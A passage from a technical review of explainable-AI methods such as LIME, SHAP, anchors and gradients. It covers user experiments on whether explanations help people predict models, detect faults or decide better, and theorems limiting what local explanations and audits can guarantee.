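When a score is a sum of points, these shortfalls equal the factors' Shapley values with the sign reversed, provided the Shapley calculation uses the same comparison group of applicants. Shapley values could therefore supply the reasons for a notice about such a score. The meaning of "substantially similar" is less clear for a model in which factors interact, because no factor has its own points to compare with an average.

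LIME is riskier for this purpose. Its bins can reduce an important factor's coefficient to zero, so a lender that copied LIME's top four features into a notice could unknowingly leave out a principal reason.

Even the accepted methods leave the lender some choice. In the example, income is the main reason for the refusal when the applicant is compared with all applicants, but debt is the main reason when the applicant is compared with those who just passed. An applicant who wanted to try again would try to raise their income after the first notice and pay off debt after the second.

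## Whether explanations help people: experiments from 2020 to 2026

The legal duties to explain a decision are based on the assumption that people can use the explanation. Researchers have tested this by measuring whether an explanation helps someone predict a model's output, notice that the model is faulty, decide more accurately with the model's help, or feel more confident. An explanation that helps with one of these may not help with another. For example, someone may be able to predict a bad model's output and still follow its advice, and people can become more confident without becoming more accurate.

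### Predicting the model's output

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether LIME, anchors and three other methods help people predict what a model will do. They called a model simulatable if a person can predict its output on new inputs. Lipton's stricter definition requires that a person be able to work through the model's calculations.

They recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, and excluded three for low screening scores or implausibly fast answers. One neural network classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000. One of their two tests worked as follows:

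1. The students studied 16 inputs with the true labels and the model's predictions.
2. They predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. They studied the original 16 inputs again, this time with explanations.
4. They predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again.

In the other test, the students saw an input and the model's prediction for it, then predicted the model's output for an edited copy of the input. They did this first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one.

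The income model was right for 83.5% of people, so a student who knew every person's true income class could have predicted its output 83.5% of the time without understanding the model. Hase and Bansal prevented this by using equal numbers of correct and incorrect predictions from each class, which lowered that strategy's score to 50%. The students also had to answer every question, so a method could not benefit from rules that covered only a few easy cases.

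Before seeing explanations, students predicted the model's output correctly 62.7% of the time for text and 70.7% for income records. The table shows the change in their accuracy afterwards, in percentage points. The first two result columns split the answers by type of data, and the last two split the same answers by type of test.

| Method | Text | Income records | New inputs | Edited inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
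| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchors | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype (shows a similar known case) | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary (shows edits that reverse the prediction) | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| All four combined | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only LIME's gain on income records and the prototype method's gain on edited inputs were statistically significant. LIME's gain could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 20 points. If none of the methods had any effect, about one of the 20 results would be expected to pass the 5% threshold by chance, so two significant results are modest evidence. The students also saw everything twice, and no group repeated the test without explanations. But the other groups also saw the income records twice and gained about 5 points at most, so repetition alone is unlikely to explain LIME's 11-point gain.

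LIME's failure on text may be partly due to its neighbourhood, since its weights for text describe the effect of deleting words and this test replaced them with new ones. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. Its rating changed to negative when the editing program replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid". LIME's explanation of the original prediction listed all three replaced words but gave each a weight below 0.04, against a baseline of 0.91, so nothing in it suggested that the prediction would change. The anchor for the original sentence was the word "bittersweet", so the rule no longer applied to the edited sentence.

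### Noticing a faulty model

In 2020, data scientists were the main users of explanation software, and many used it to look for faults. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) tested how well they found faults using either SHAP or a readable model that adds up one curve per feature. The pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues is of this second kind, and Caruana also co-wrote this paper.

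Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists at a large technology company exploring a model trained on census records. The researchers had planted four faults in the data. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the people earning more than $50,000 to 38, the average, which imitated a common way of filling in missing values. This produced a spike in predicted income at age 38. The researchers asked each participant about the affected features and gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion.

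Four of the 11 participants noticed the problem with age, three noticed that two features recorded the same information about education, three noticed arbitrary categories for working hours, and one noticed duplicate job categories. That is 11 detections out of a possible 44. Even so, participants rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average. One said of the spike at 38, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it", and concluded that it made sense.

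Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half saw real charts, and the rest saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. The rearranged charts lowered people's confidence that the model was reasonable, but did not significantly lower their confidence in the explanations or their willingness to deploy the model. About two-thirds of all participants rated the model as ready to deploy. Although everyone had access to a tutorial, only 5.6% could accurately describe what the score axis in a local explanation meant, and 54.6% did not understand it at all.

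People who used the readable model interpreted its charts more accurately than people who used SHAP. But the two tools explained different models, so the difference may not be due only to the explanations. The results show that data scientists often misread these tools, but because every group had one of the tools, they don't show that data scientists would have found more faults without them.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, randomly assigned 457 American hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to see a model's predictions with or without explanations, which were heatmaps on the patients' chest X-rays. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including the X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was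 a cause. They diagnosed two patients unaided and six with predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over. The model's heatmap highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, rather than the lungs. Clinicians could therefore have noticed that the model was using the wrong part of the image.

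| What clinicians saw | Change from unaided accuracy of 73.0%, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | 0.5 to 5.2 |
| Standard model with heatmap | +4.4 | 2.0 to 6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The biased predictions reduced clinicians' accuracy far more than the standard ones improved it. With the biased model, clinicians who saw heatmaps were 2.3 points more accurate than those who did not, but the difference was not statistically significant. Its 95% interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the heatmaps could have undone more than half of the damage or made it slightly worse. The study shows that clinicians could not rely on the heatmaps to protect against a biased model, though it doesn't prove that the heatmaps were useless.

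### Why the husky result does not carry over

In both the clinicians' task and the 2016 experiment with wolves and huskies, a picture showed that the model was relying on something irrelevant, bones in the first and snow in the second. Many more students named the snow after seeing explanations, but most of the damage from the biased medical models remained when clinicians saw explanations.

One likely reason is that the participants had different tasks. The students had to judge the classifier, while the clinicians had to diagnose a patient and mostly saw information about the patient. People who use a model at work are usually in the clinicians' position, since their job is to decide a case rather than audit the model.

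The flaw was also easier to recognise in the husky experiment. Snow is visible in an ordinary photograph, and the same flaw appeared repeatedly in the explanations. The students only had to name the snow, whereas a clinician who saw a highlighted collarbone had to realise that the model was ignoring the lungs, doubt its prediction, and make a better diagnosis without it.

The husky experiment included only a bad classifier, so it also could not show how much indiscriminate distrust harms decisions in ordinary use. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. A person who always follows it also gets 90 right. If explanations lead that person to reject four of the ten wrong answers and five of the 90 right ones, the score falls to 89. An explanation improves decisions only if it leads people to correct more errors than they introduce by rejecting right answers.

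### Deciding more accurately

A model's prediction can improve decisions without any explanation, so a fair test compares people who see both with people who see only the prediction. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans unaided, then with a model's predictions, and then with heatmaps as well. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided and 87.7% with predictions. Adding SmoothGrad heatmaps raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further improvement. If the experiment had compared only the first and last stages, the heatmaps would have appeared to add six points, when most of that gain came from the predictions.

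*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, found 13 studies that tested whether explanations affected performance in medical decisions. Explanations improved it in five, had no effect in six and made it worse in two. This count rules out the claim that explanations reliably help, but it doesn't account for the size and quality of the studies, and many small studies could miss a modest benefit.

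Simpler information sometimes helps people as much as an explanation does. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes an experiment in which people and a model together outperformed the model alone, but explanations did not help significantly more than showing the model's predicted probabilities. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) cites another in which people performed similarly whether they were told that the model was highly accurate or given feature-based explanations. Developers can provide both pieces of information without LIME or SHAP.

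The largest body of evidence comes from a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, which covered 74 studies of people working with AI systems on tasks such as classifying images and predicting house prices. On average, a person and an AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, and explanations did not change this. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025, revised August 2026) reanalysed the same studies and found a possible exception.

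They looked at whether participants received feedback, meaning that they learned the correct answer after each case. Only ten of the 74 studies included groups that did. The outcome is the difference in performance between the combination and the better of the two alone, measured in standard deviations. Among groups that saw explanations, the results were:

| | Number of results | Average difference | 95% interval |
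|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

The negative figure compares a person and model working together with whichever of the two performs better alone, not with people who saw the same predictions without explanations, so it does not mean that explanations made people worse. If a model is more accurate than its users and they sometimes overrule it wrongly, the figure can be negative even when explanations help a little.

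The positive figure is uncertain, since its interval includes zero. The difference between the two rows is 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. No study randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways, such as having tasks that were easier to learn. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis, adding 12 other study characteristics one at a time, and the direction of the effect stayed the same. They still describe the result as correlational and call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

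The newer evidence supports the earlier finding that explanations often add little to a prediction. It also suggests that researchers may have tested them under unfavourable conditions. The typical study in the meta-analysis had one session, about 30 cases, no practice and no feedback, so participants had little chance to learn when the model was wrong.

### Feeling confident

Asking people whether an explanation helped is much easier than measuring whether it did. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) separates perceived performance from actual performance. One question it classifies under perceived performance is whether a tool improved the respondent's accuracy in grading spleen injuries, and a doctor can sincerely answer yes without having become more accurate.

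Hase and Bansal checked whether such opinions are informative. The students in their study rated how well each explanation showed why the model made its prediction, on a scale from 1 to 7. LIME and the combined method received the highest ratings for both text and income records, although the combined method improved accuracy on income records by only 0.3 points. In the test with edited inputs, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and 5.2 points for text, and between −2.6 and 5.3 points for income records. A small positive relationship is possible, but the ratings could not replace testing accuracy directly.

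Confidence can also rise for reasons unrelated to the explanation. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, clinicians estimated gestational age on their own, then with a model's prediction, and then with both a prediction and an explanation. They became more confident across the stages, but the explanations did not significantly change how much they relied on the model or said they trusted it. Those who found the explanations helpful became more confident about some estimates and less confident about others, perhaps because they were using the explanations to judge individual cases. The rest may have become more confident because they were doing the task for the third time.

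Lower trust can be a good result when a system's advice is wrong. The scoping review of medical decisions found studies in which explanations of wrong advice reduced clinicians' trust in the system, which could stop them from following that advice. Average trust cannot show this effect because it combines trust in right and wrong advice. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) therefore recommends measuring accuracy and recovery from the model's errors as well as confidence and trust.

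### Fewer than 1%?

Most papers on explanation methods do not test them on people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found human evaluations in 128 of 18,254 papers, or 0.7%. With a librarian's help, they collected papers whose titles or abstracts contained phrases such as "explainable AI" or "interpretable machine learning". They then narrowed the search to papers with signs of human testing and read the 253 that remained. Of the 125 without a relevant human evaluation, 109 had none and 16 were off topic.

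This method probably greatly undercounts human tests. The narrower search required a word such as "human" or "user" closely followed by one such as "experiment", "test", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". It did not include "user study", "participants" or "survey". The titles and abstracts of the studies by Kaur and Jabbour contain neither "human" nor "user", so the search could not have counted them. Suh and colleagues also did not read a sample of the roughly 18,000 papers the search rejected, which would have shown how many tests it missed.

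The denominator is also too broad. A paper that uses SHAP to study a chemical process can mention explainable AI in its abstract without claiming that a new method helps people. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that some such papers don't need a user study, but they expect these to be a small minority.

They argue that even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7%. Other surveys suggest the error could be larger. Suh and colleagues cite a review of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, which found that one in five evaluated their methods with users. They also cite a review of 25 papers on explaining reinforcement learning, of which eight did so. Those papers may not be typical either, but neither review relied on a keyword search to detect human tests. Most papers almost certainly include no such test, but 0.7% is not a good estimate of how many do.

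Suh and colleagues' findings from reading the papers are more reliable. Of the 237 relevant papers that used terms for human testing, 46% reported no such test. Thirteen of the 128 papers with a test did not give the number of participants, and some relied on two or three experts. Many simply asked people whether they found the output explainable, or compared it with an obviously worse explanation.

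### Are the displays or the users to blame?

Defenders of explanation methods can reply that these experiments tested confusing charts on people who had not learned to read them. Kaur and colleagues found some support for this. Several participants complained that SHAP's charts showed unexplained numbers and used different scales. Skill also seems to matter, since more experienced participants read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model.

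But a tutorial was not enough to produce that skill. Hase and Bansal also trained their students and excluded those who failed a screening test, yet most methods showed no clear benefit. Kaur et al. (2024) noted that several companies had released toolkits with interactive features, but that studies still found practitioners and lay users misusing and over-trusting such tools.

The clinical experiment's result is harder to attribute to how the explanations were displayed. In an interview published by The Hospitalist, Jabbour said the team had meant the faults to be obvious, with the model focused entirely on areas unrelated to the illness, and had expected clinicians to notice them. But the participants completed a web survey, and specialists more used to reading such images might have understood the heatmaps better.

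Explanations can also fail to help partly because they contain nothing useful for the decision. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two earlier experiments to estimate how much the explanations could have helped. In one, people judged whether a text was deceptive, and all three kinds of explanation reliably improved their decisions. In the other, they judged whether a review was positive, and the explanations offered little information that people did not already have. Someone who can read a review doesn't need a list of its positive words to tell that it is positive, so a clearer chart would not have made the explanations more informative.

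Counterfactual images, which show how an image would have to differ to change the prediction, may suit people better than LIME. The review of medical imaging describes an experiment that randomly assigned 118 people to counterfactual images, LIME or another method that highlights parts of an image. The counterfactual images scored significantly higher on understanding, trust and satisfaction. However, the participants were not medical experts, and trust and satisfaction are not evidence of better decisions.

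The reanalysis by Berger and colleagues suggests that practice with feedback may help more than a tutorial, because people can learn which explanations accompany wrong predictions. But feedback is useful only if it is accurate and prompt, and outside the laboratory it is often neither. For example, a judge who detains a defendant never learns whether that person would have been arrested again if released.

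## Theorems on what local explanations can guarantee, 2022 to 2026

Since 2022, researchers have proved that a single local explanation rules out very few of the ways a model might behave, unless the reader already knows something else about the model, such as how sharply its output can change. Reading the explanation more carefully doesn't remove this limit. Most of these theorems cover Shapley values and exact gradients, and they apply only partly to LIME.

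### Complete and linear attributions

Suppose a loan applicant wants to know whether a slightly higher income would raise their score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked whether feature attributions can answer such questions. Their main theorem, which appeared in a journal in 2024, concerns methods with two properties. A method is complete if its attributions φ_j add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a baseline distribution of inputs:

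$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - E[f(X)]$$

This is Lundberg and Lee's local accuracy, with the average output as the base value. A method is linear if, whenever f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d), each feature j gets the attribution it would get if f_j were the whole model. SHAP with marginal averages has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients for sufficiently smooth models.

For a model that is such a sum, the two properties allow only one attribution, φ_j = f_j(x_j) − E[f_j(X_j)]. It depends on the value of f_j at the input and on its average, and whether f_j rises or falls around x_j can't be determined from these two numbers. Two invented credit models illustrate this. Applicants' incomes are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and scores change linearly between the values in the table. The attribution is for an applicant with an income of 0.5.

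| Income | Score in model A | Score in model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Average over all applicants | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Attribution for income | +0.08 | +0.08 |

A small raise can help an applicant under one model and hurt them under another, even when every complete method gives income the same attribution in both. Kumar and colleagues had already found a curve on which a positive attribution is a bad guide to how to change the feature. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, in a rich enough class of models, such a pair of models exists for any input and any two local behaviours.

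In the theorem, a user sees only the attribution and must choose between two hypotheses about how f behaves within a distance δ of x_j, such as "rises" and "falls". Specificity is the user's lowest chance of answering correctly over all the models that fit the first hypothesis, and sensitivity is the lowest chance over those that fit the second. For every complete and linear method and every decision rule,

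$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 for each, so no rule beats guessing. The proof works like the table:

1. Fix how the model behaves within δ of x_j.
2. Attach a straight line outside that interval (incomes from 0.6 to 1 in the example).
3. Tilt the line until the model's average output produces the desired attribution. This does not affect the model near x_j.
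4. Do the same for the other hypothesis, aiming for the same attribution. Any rule must then treat the two models identically, so its chance of being right about one equals its chance of being wrong about the other.

Han and colleagues' no-free-lunch theorem guarantees only that an explanation fails in some neighbourhood, whereas the result here shows failure in the neighbourhood the user asked about. This second result assumes that the feature is continuous, that the baseline includes inputs outside the interval, and that the class of possible models includes piecewise linear functions, as it does for ordinary neural networks. It does not apply if the user knows the model is linear.

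The result also covers only the worst case, so attributions could still work well for most models that people train. Bilodeau and colleagues give two reasons to doubt this. The first is a proof that, for a family of simple curves, the attribution and the slope have opposite signs more than a quarter of the time. One example is f(x) = ax² − x at x = 1, with a baseline whose values average 0 and whose squares average 0.6. The attribution is 0.4a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1, so their signs differ whenever a is between 0.5 and 2.5. If a comes from a standard normal distribution, this happens about 30% of the time.

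They also trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image data sets. They used attributions to judge whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular data sets, but no method clearly beat guessing on images, where each feature was a single pixel.

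The theorem does not cover LIME, because LIME is not complete. In the earlier example with four bins, a slope of 10 and an input of 1, a complete method must attribute 10 to the feature, but LIME attributes about 33. LIME's default version for tabular data does satisfy linearity, apart from sampling noise and the small ridge penalty. This follows from Garreau and von Luxburg's results that the explanation of a sum is the sum of the explanations and that an unused feature gets a coefficient of zero.

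Default LIME nevertheless fails on a similar construction. Its coefficient for age depends only on average outputs inside and outside the patient's age bin. If risk rose across that bin in one model and fell in another, but both had the same average over the bin and identical outputs everywhere else, LIME would give them the same coefficients. The good results for LIME in the experiments came from a different version, which adds random noise to the features and has no bins.

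### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and then querying the model about it. For example, an auditor who suspects that an X-ray model responds to a watermark could test whether increasing one watermark pixel by up to δ ever changes the output by ε or more. For this test, the auditor needs to know a limit L on how fast the output can change as the pixel changes.

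The auditor draws random values for the pixel from the interval, queries the model at each, and reports a dependence if any output differs from the original. This never raises a false alarm about a pixel that has no effect. If the output does change by ε somewhere inside the interval, the speed limit prevents it from returning to its original value at once, so it must differ from that value over a stretch at least 2ε/L long. The chance that n random queries detect the change is therefore at least

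$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, one query has a 40% chance of finding the change and five have a 92% chance. Five targeted queries can therefore answer a narrow question that LIME may not answer with its usual 5,000.

The number of queries an auditor needs grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten watermark pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that detecting over 90% of such dependences takes roughly 20,000 queries. Without a limit on how fast the model's output can change, no number of queries is enough, because the output could jump between any two queried values.

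### Checking explanations from pooled records

Loan applicants usually cannot query the model, but they can share the decisions and explanations they receive. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) considers an auditor who collects many people's data, decisions and explanations, and tries to estimate how often the explanations match the model without being able to choose new inputs.

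They define a local explanation as a region R_x around the input together with a simple classifier g_x that should agree with the model f inside the region. An anchor fits this definition because its region contains all the cases that satisfy the rule, and g_x puts them all in the same class. The explanation's local loss is the share of real cases in R_x on which g_x and f disagree. The auditor has to estimate how many people received an explanation whose local loss exceeds a threshold such as 10%.

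To check one person's explanation, the auditor needs records of other people in the same region. If an anchor covers 5% of applicants, 2,000 pooled records include about 100 people it covers, which is enough to notice that a rule with a claimed precision of 95% is right only 80% of the time. If the region contains one applicant in a million, the 2,000 records probably include nobody else from it.

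Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg call the smallest share of the population in any explanation's region its locality, λ. (A low value therefore means a very local explanation.) They proved that for every auditing method, there are a classifier and a set of explanations on which the method fails at least a third of the time if the number of records is at most

$$\frac{c_0}{\varepsilon\,\lambda^{1 - c_1\varepsilon}}$$

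Here ε is the larger of two error tolerances, and c₀ and c₁ are constants. For small ε, the number of records the auditor needs is roughly proportional to 1/λ. The hard part of the proof is ruling out an auditor who succeeds by combining weak evidence from many nearly empty regions. The proof does this with a random family of classifiers, built so that a few records from a region contain no information about which classifier the provider chose. A second theorem gives an auditing method for which the number of records also grows in proportion to 1/λ, so auditing is feasible when the regions are large.

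In high dimensions, the region where a local explanation is accurate can be extremely small. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg describe data on three nested spheres, where the middle sphere belongs to a different class from the other two. Around a point on the outer sphere, a linear classifier cannot match the curve of the spheres across a large ball, and a small ball contains almost no data. With d features, either the classifier is wrong on at least a sixth of the cases in the ball, or the ball contains at most 3^(1−d) of all cases. That bound is one case in 19,683 for ten features and about one in 1.2 billion for twenty.

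The spheres are an artificial example, and the paper argues that practical explanations have tiny regions but does not measure them. Shapley values fall outside the framework because they have no region. LIME fits it only loosely, since its output does not state where the surrogate applies. For tables, LIME's default kernel gives substantial weight even to copies that share no bins with the input, so the lack of a stated region to check might be a bigger problem for an auditor than a shortage of records. The result also does not restrict a regulator who can query the model at chosen inputs.

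### Informative explanations

In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) start from the conjecture that a function must be simple if it has useful local explanations at every input. They define "useful" by comparing what a person knows about the model before and after receiving an explanation.

The person starts with a class 𝓕 of functions that the model could be, such as all decision trees with at most three levels of questions. The prediction f(x₀) narrows the class to 𝓕_predict, the functions that give the same output at x₀. The explanation narrows it further to 𝓕_explain, the functions that also have the same explanation at x₀. The explanation is informative if 𝓕_explain is less complex than 𝓕_predict.

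Complexity here means Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a set of functions can fit random labels. Draw n random inputs, give each a label σᵢ of +1 or −1 by tossing a coin, and find the function in the set whose outputs match the labels best. The complexity is the average score of that best match:

$$R_n(\mathcal{F}) = E\left[\sup_{g \in \mathcal{F}} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma_i\, g(x_i)\right]$$

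A set with only one function scores 0, because a single function does no better than chance, on average, at predicting coin tosses. A set of functions with outputs between −1 and 1 scores 1 if it can match any labels. The definition excludes true but useless explanations, such as "the output is 0.7 because the model returned 0.7", because they leave the set unchanged.

A small example shows how much depends on the class. Suppose inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the model's output at x₀ = 0 is 0, and n = 1. If the model is a straight line with a slope between −1 and 1, the best line for a random input x and label scores |x|, which averages 0.5. The gradient at 0 gives the slope, so only one line remains and the complexity is 0.

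Now suppose the model can be any differentiable function that stays within 0.01 of such a line. The explanation leaves the complexity unchanged at 0.52, because a function in this class can bend sharply near 0 to have any slope there and return to its course before it reaches x. For example, f(x) = 0.5x − 0.005 sin(1000x) has a gradient of −4.5 at 0 but stays within 0.005 of the line y = 0.5x.

The same bending argument shows that gradients are uninformative for the class of all differentiable functions with outputs between −1 and 1, and for polynomials of unlimited degree. Limiting the function's steepness does not change this, because the slope can still change abruptly.

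Showing that Shapley values are uninformative for deep decision trees takes a different argument, because these values depend on the model's outputs far from the input. With marginal averages, they are calculated from cases that share some feature values exactly with x₀. A random case with continuous features almost never does. A tree of unlimited depth can therefore isolate each of the n random cases in a tiny region and give it any label without changing the Shapley values. The model's average output must also stay the same, but changing the tree's outputs elsewhere can offset any shift. A tree that returns the maximum output of 1 everywhere is an exception, because any change would lower its average. Shapley values are also uninformative for sums of deep one-feature trees, even though each value is then exactly the feature's own contribution minus its average.

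An anchor with a precision of 95% is also uninformative for trees of unlimited depth, because a deep enough tree can put all n random cases among the 5% of exceptions. Counterfactuals are uninformative for large function classes as well. A counterfactual shows that one other input is classified differently, and a flexible function can meet that condition while fitting any labels elsewhere.

These proofs are convincing, but the definition is strict. Someone who receives the anchor learns that a randomly drawn case satisfying the rule has a 95% chance of getting the same class, which is useful however complicated the model is. Shapley values reveal the model's average output, which equals f(x₀) minus their sum. Neither fact counts under the definition, because it is based on whichever function best fits the random labels, and that function can treat the random cases as exceptions. Without further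 assumptions, then, such explanations set no limits on what the model does with a given handful of new cases. This is a more accurate conclusion than Günther and colleagues' claim that they provide no "tangible information" about a complex model.

### Whether the gradient results reach LIME

Günther and colleagues describe LIME as an approximate gradient and expect many of their gradient results to extend to gradients averaged over small neighbourhoods, but they have no theorem about LIME itself. Since LIME's neighbourhood is often large, each result needs to be checked separately for LIME.

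The negative result for all differentiable functions extends to LIME when the features are continuous. With a fixed random seed, LIME's coefficients depend only on the model's outputs for, say, 5,000 perturbed copies, and a random new case is almost certainly not among them. A differentiable function can match all 5,000 outputs and still take any value between −1 and 1 at the new cases, so the explanation does not reduce the complexity. This would be true even if the user received all 5,000 outputs, because the user would still need an assumption about how f behaves between the copies.

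The result for wiggly lines does not extend to LIME. For tabular data, each LIME coefficient is a difference between two averages, and a wiggle of at most 0.01 can change each average by at most 0.01. For an input of 0.25, with four equal bins between −1 and 1 and copies spread evenly within each bin, the average feature value is 0.25 inside the input's bin and −0.083 outside it. The coefficient is therefore a third of the line's slope, to within 0.02. Apart from sampling noise, LIME thus determines the slope to within 0.06, although the exact gradient is uninformative for this class.

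The positive result for straight lines does not always extend to LIME. In the earlier example with five bins, LIME's coefficient is zero whatever the slope, so it rules out no line, whereas the gradient would identify the line exactly.

The assumption of continuous features fails for text. LIME can make only four copies of the review "not bad" by keeping or deleting each word, so its two weights restrict how the classifier can treat those copies. A review with 100 distinct words has about 10³⁰ possible copies, and a hundred weights restrict how the classifier can treat them much less.

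### Correlated features and retrained models

An explanation can describe one model correctly but give little information about other equally accurate models. In the preprint *The Attribution Impossibility*, independent researchers Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) examined this uncertainty for global feature rankings, such as a ranking by average absolute SHAP value over a data set.

Suppose two features are almost identical. The models 10x₁ and 10x₂ then make almost identical predictions, but x₁ is the most important feature in one and x₂ in the other. Which model a developer gets may depend on the random seed. Caraker and colleagues consider three requirements for a ranking:

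- Faithful: it orders features as the attributions of each model do.
- Stable: it is the same for every model the training procedure could produce.
- Complete: it puts every pair of features in some order. (This is unrelated to the completeness of SHAP.)

If two models order a pair of features in opposite ways, no ranking can meet all three requirements. The proof is simply that a single fixed order must contradict one of the models. It is harder to determine when such pairs of models exist. Caraker and colleagues argue that they are inevitable when features are correlated and training treats those features symmetrically, but acknowledge that one step of the argument is informal. They checked the main theorem and many others with the proof-checking program Lean. This confirms that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but not that the assumptions describe how people train models.

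Their remedy is to train several models, average the attributions and report features as tied when the average cannot separate them. In simulated data with a correlation of 0.9, the order of two correlated features flipped between runs 18.7% of the time with single models and 3.7% with averages over 25 models. Some of the preprint's other figures look unreliable. For what appear to be the same settings, one table shows flips in 48% of comparisons and another shows none. The preprint also claims that Bilodeau and colleagues proved that completeness and linearity are incompatible, although SHAP has both.

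The theorem does not show that an explanation of a fixed model is wrong. Caraker and colleagues worry that a lender's stated reason for refusing credit could change from income to debt-to-income ratio when the lender retrains its model with another seed. But retraining produces a different model, and each reason could be correct for its own model. American law requires the lender to state the factors that its scoring system actually used, so the lender has to explain the model it deployed. An explanation averaged over 25 models could include a factor that the deployed model ignores.

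Even a perfect explanation of one model could mislead a scientist who wants to know which features predict a disease, because it could attribute the whole prediction to one of two interchangeable features. Averaging explanations over several models helps, but it does not correct errors that LIME makes about every model, such as those caused by grouping feature values into bins.

### What remains guaranteed

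For a fixed model f, the strength of an explanation's guarantee depends on what else the user knows about f. The table assumes exact calculations, with no sampling noise.

| What the user knows about f | Explanation | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| It is linear | Gradient | The whole function, given one output |
| It is a sum of one-feature functions | Shapley values | Each feature's contribution relative to its average, but not its slope |
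| Its slope changes at a limited rate | Gradient | Outputs near the input, within a known error |
| It is a decision tree of limited depth | Shapley values, anchor or counterfactual | Some restriction on the rest of the tree |
| Nothing | Anchor with 100% precision | The same class for practically every case that satisfies the rule |
| Nothing | Nearest counterfactual | The same class for every closer input |
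| Nothing | LIME for tables, default version | A difference between two weighted averages, which is zero for an unused feature |

The guarantee for gradients comes from a standard inequality. If the slope changes by at most β per unit of distance, then

$$\big|f(x) - f(x_0) - \nabla f(x_0)\cdot(x - x_0)\big| \le \frac{\beta}{2}\,\|x - x_0\|^2$$

Suppose a patient's predicted risk rises by 2 percentage points per year of age, and this rate changes by at most 0.1 points for each further year. The model must then predict a risk between 8.75 and 11.25 points higher for an otherwise identical patient who is five years older.

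This limit only has to hold near the input being explained. Günther and colleagues propose that providers certify a radius r around the input and the most that the explanation can change per unit of distance within it. They proved that a gradient with such a certificate is informative even if the function's slope can change abruptly elsewhere, provided the slope's size is bounded. They doubt that local explanations without additions of this kind are suitable for legal duties such as Article 86 of the AI Act. The provider would have to derive the certificate from the model's internals, because queries alone cannot rule out a sharp bend between the queried points. An applicant who cannot check that derivation still has to trust the provider or a regulator.

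Anchors with 100% precision and nearest counterfactuals describe the model over a whole region, so they need no assumption about f, but they are hard to verify. Even if 1,000 random cases that satisfy a rule all get the same class, exceptions could plausibly make up 0.3% of the cases the rule covers. Counterfactual software usually finds a nearby input with a different class without proving that it is the nearest.

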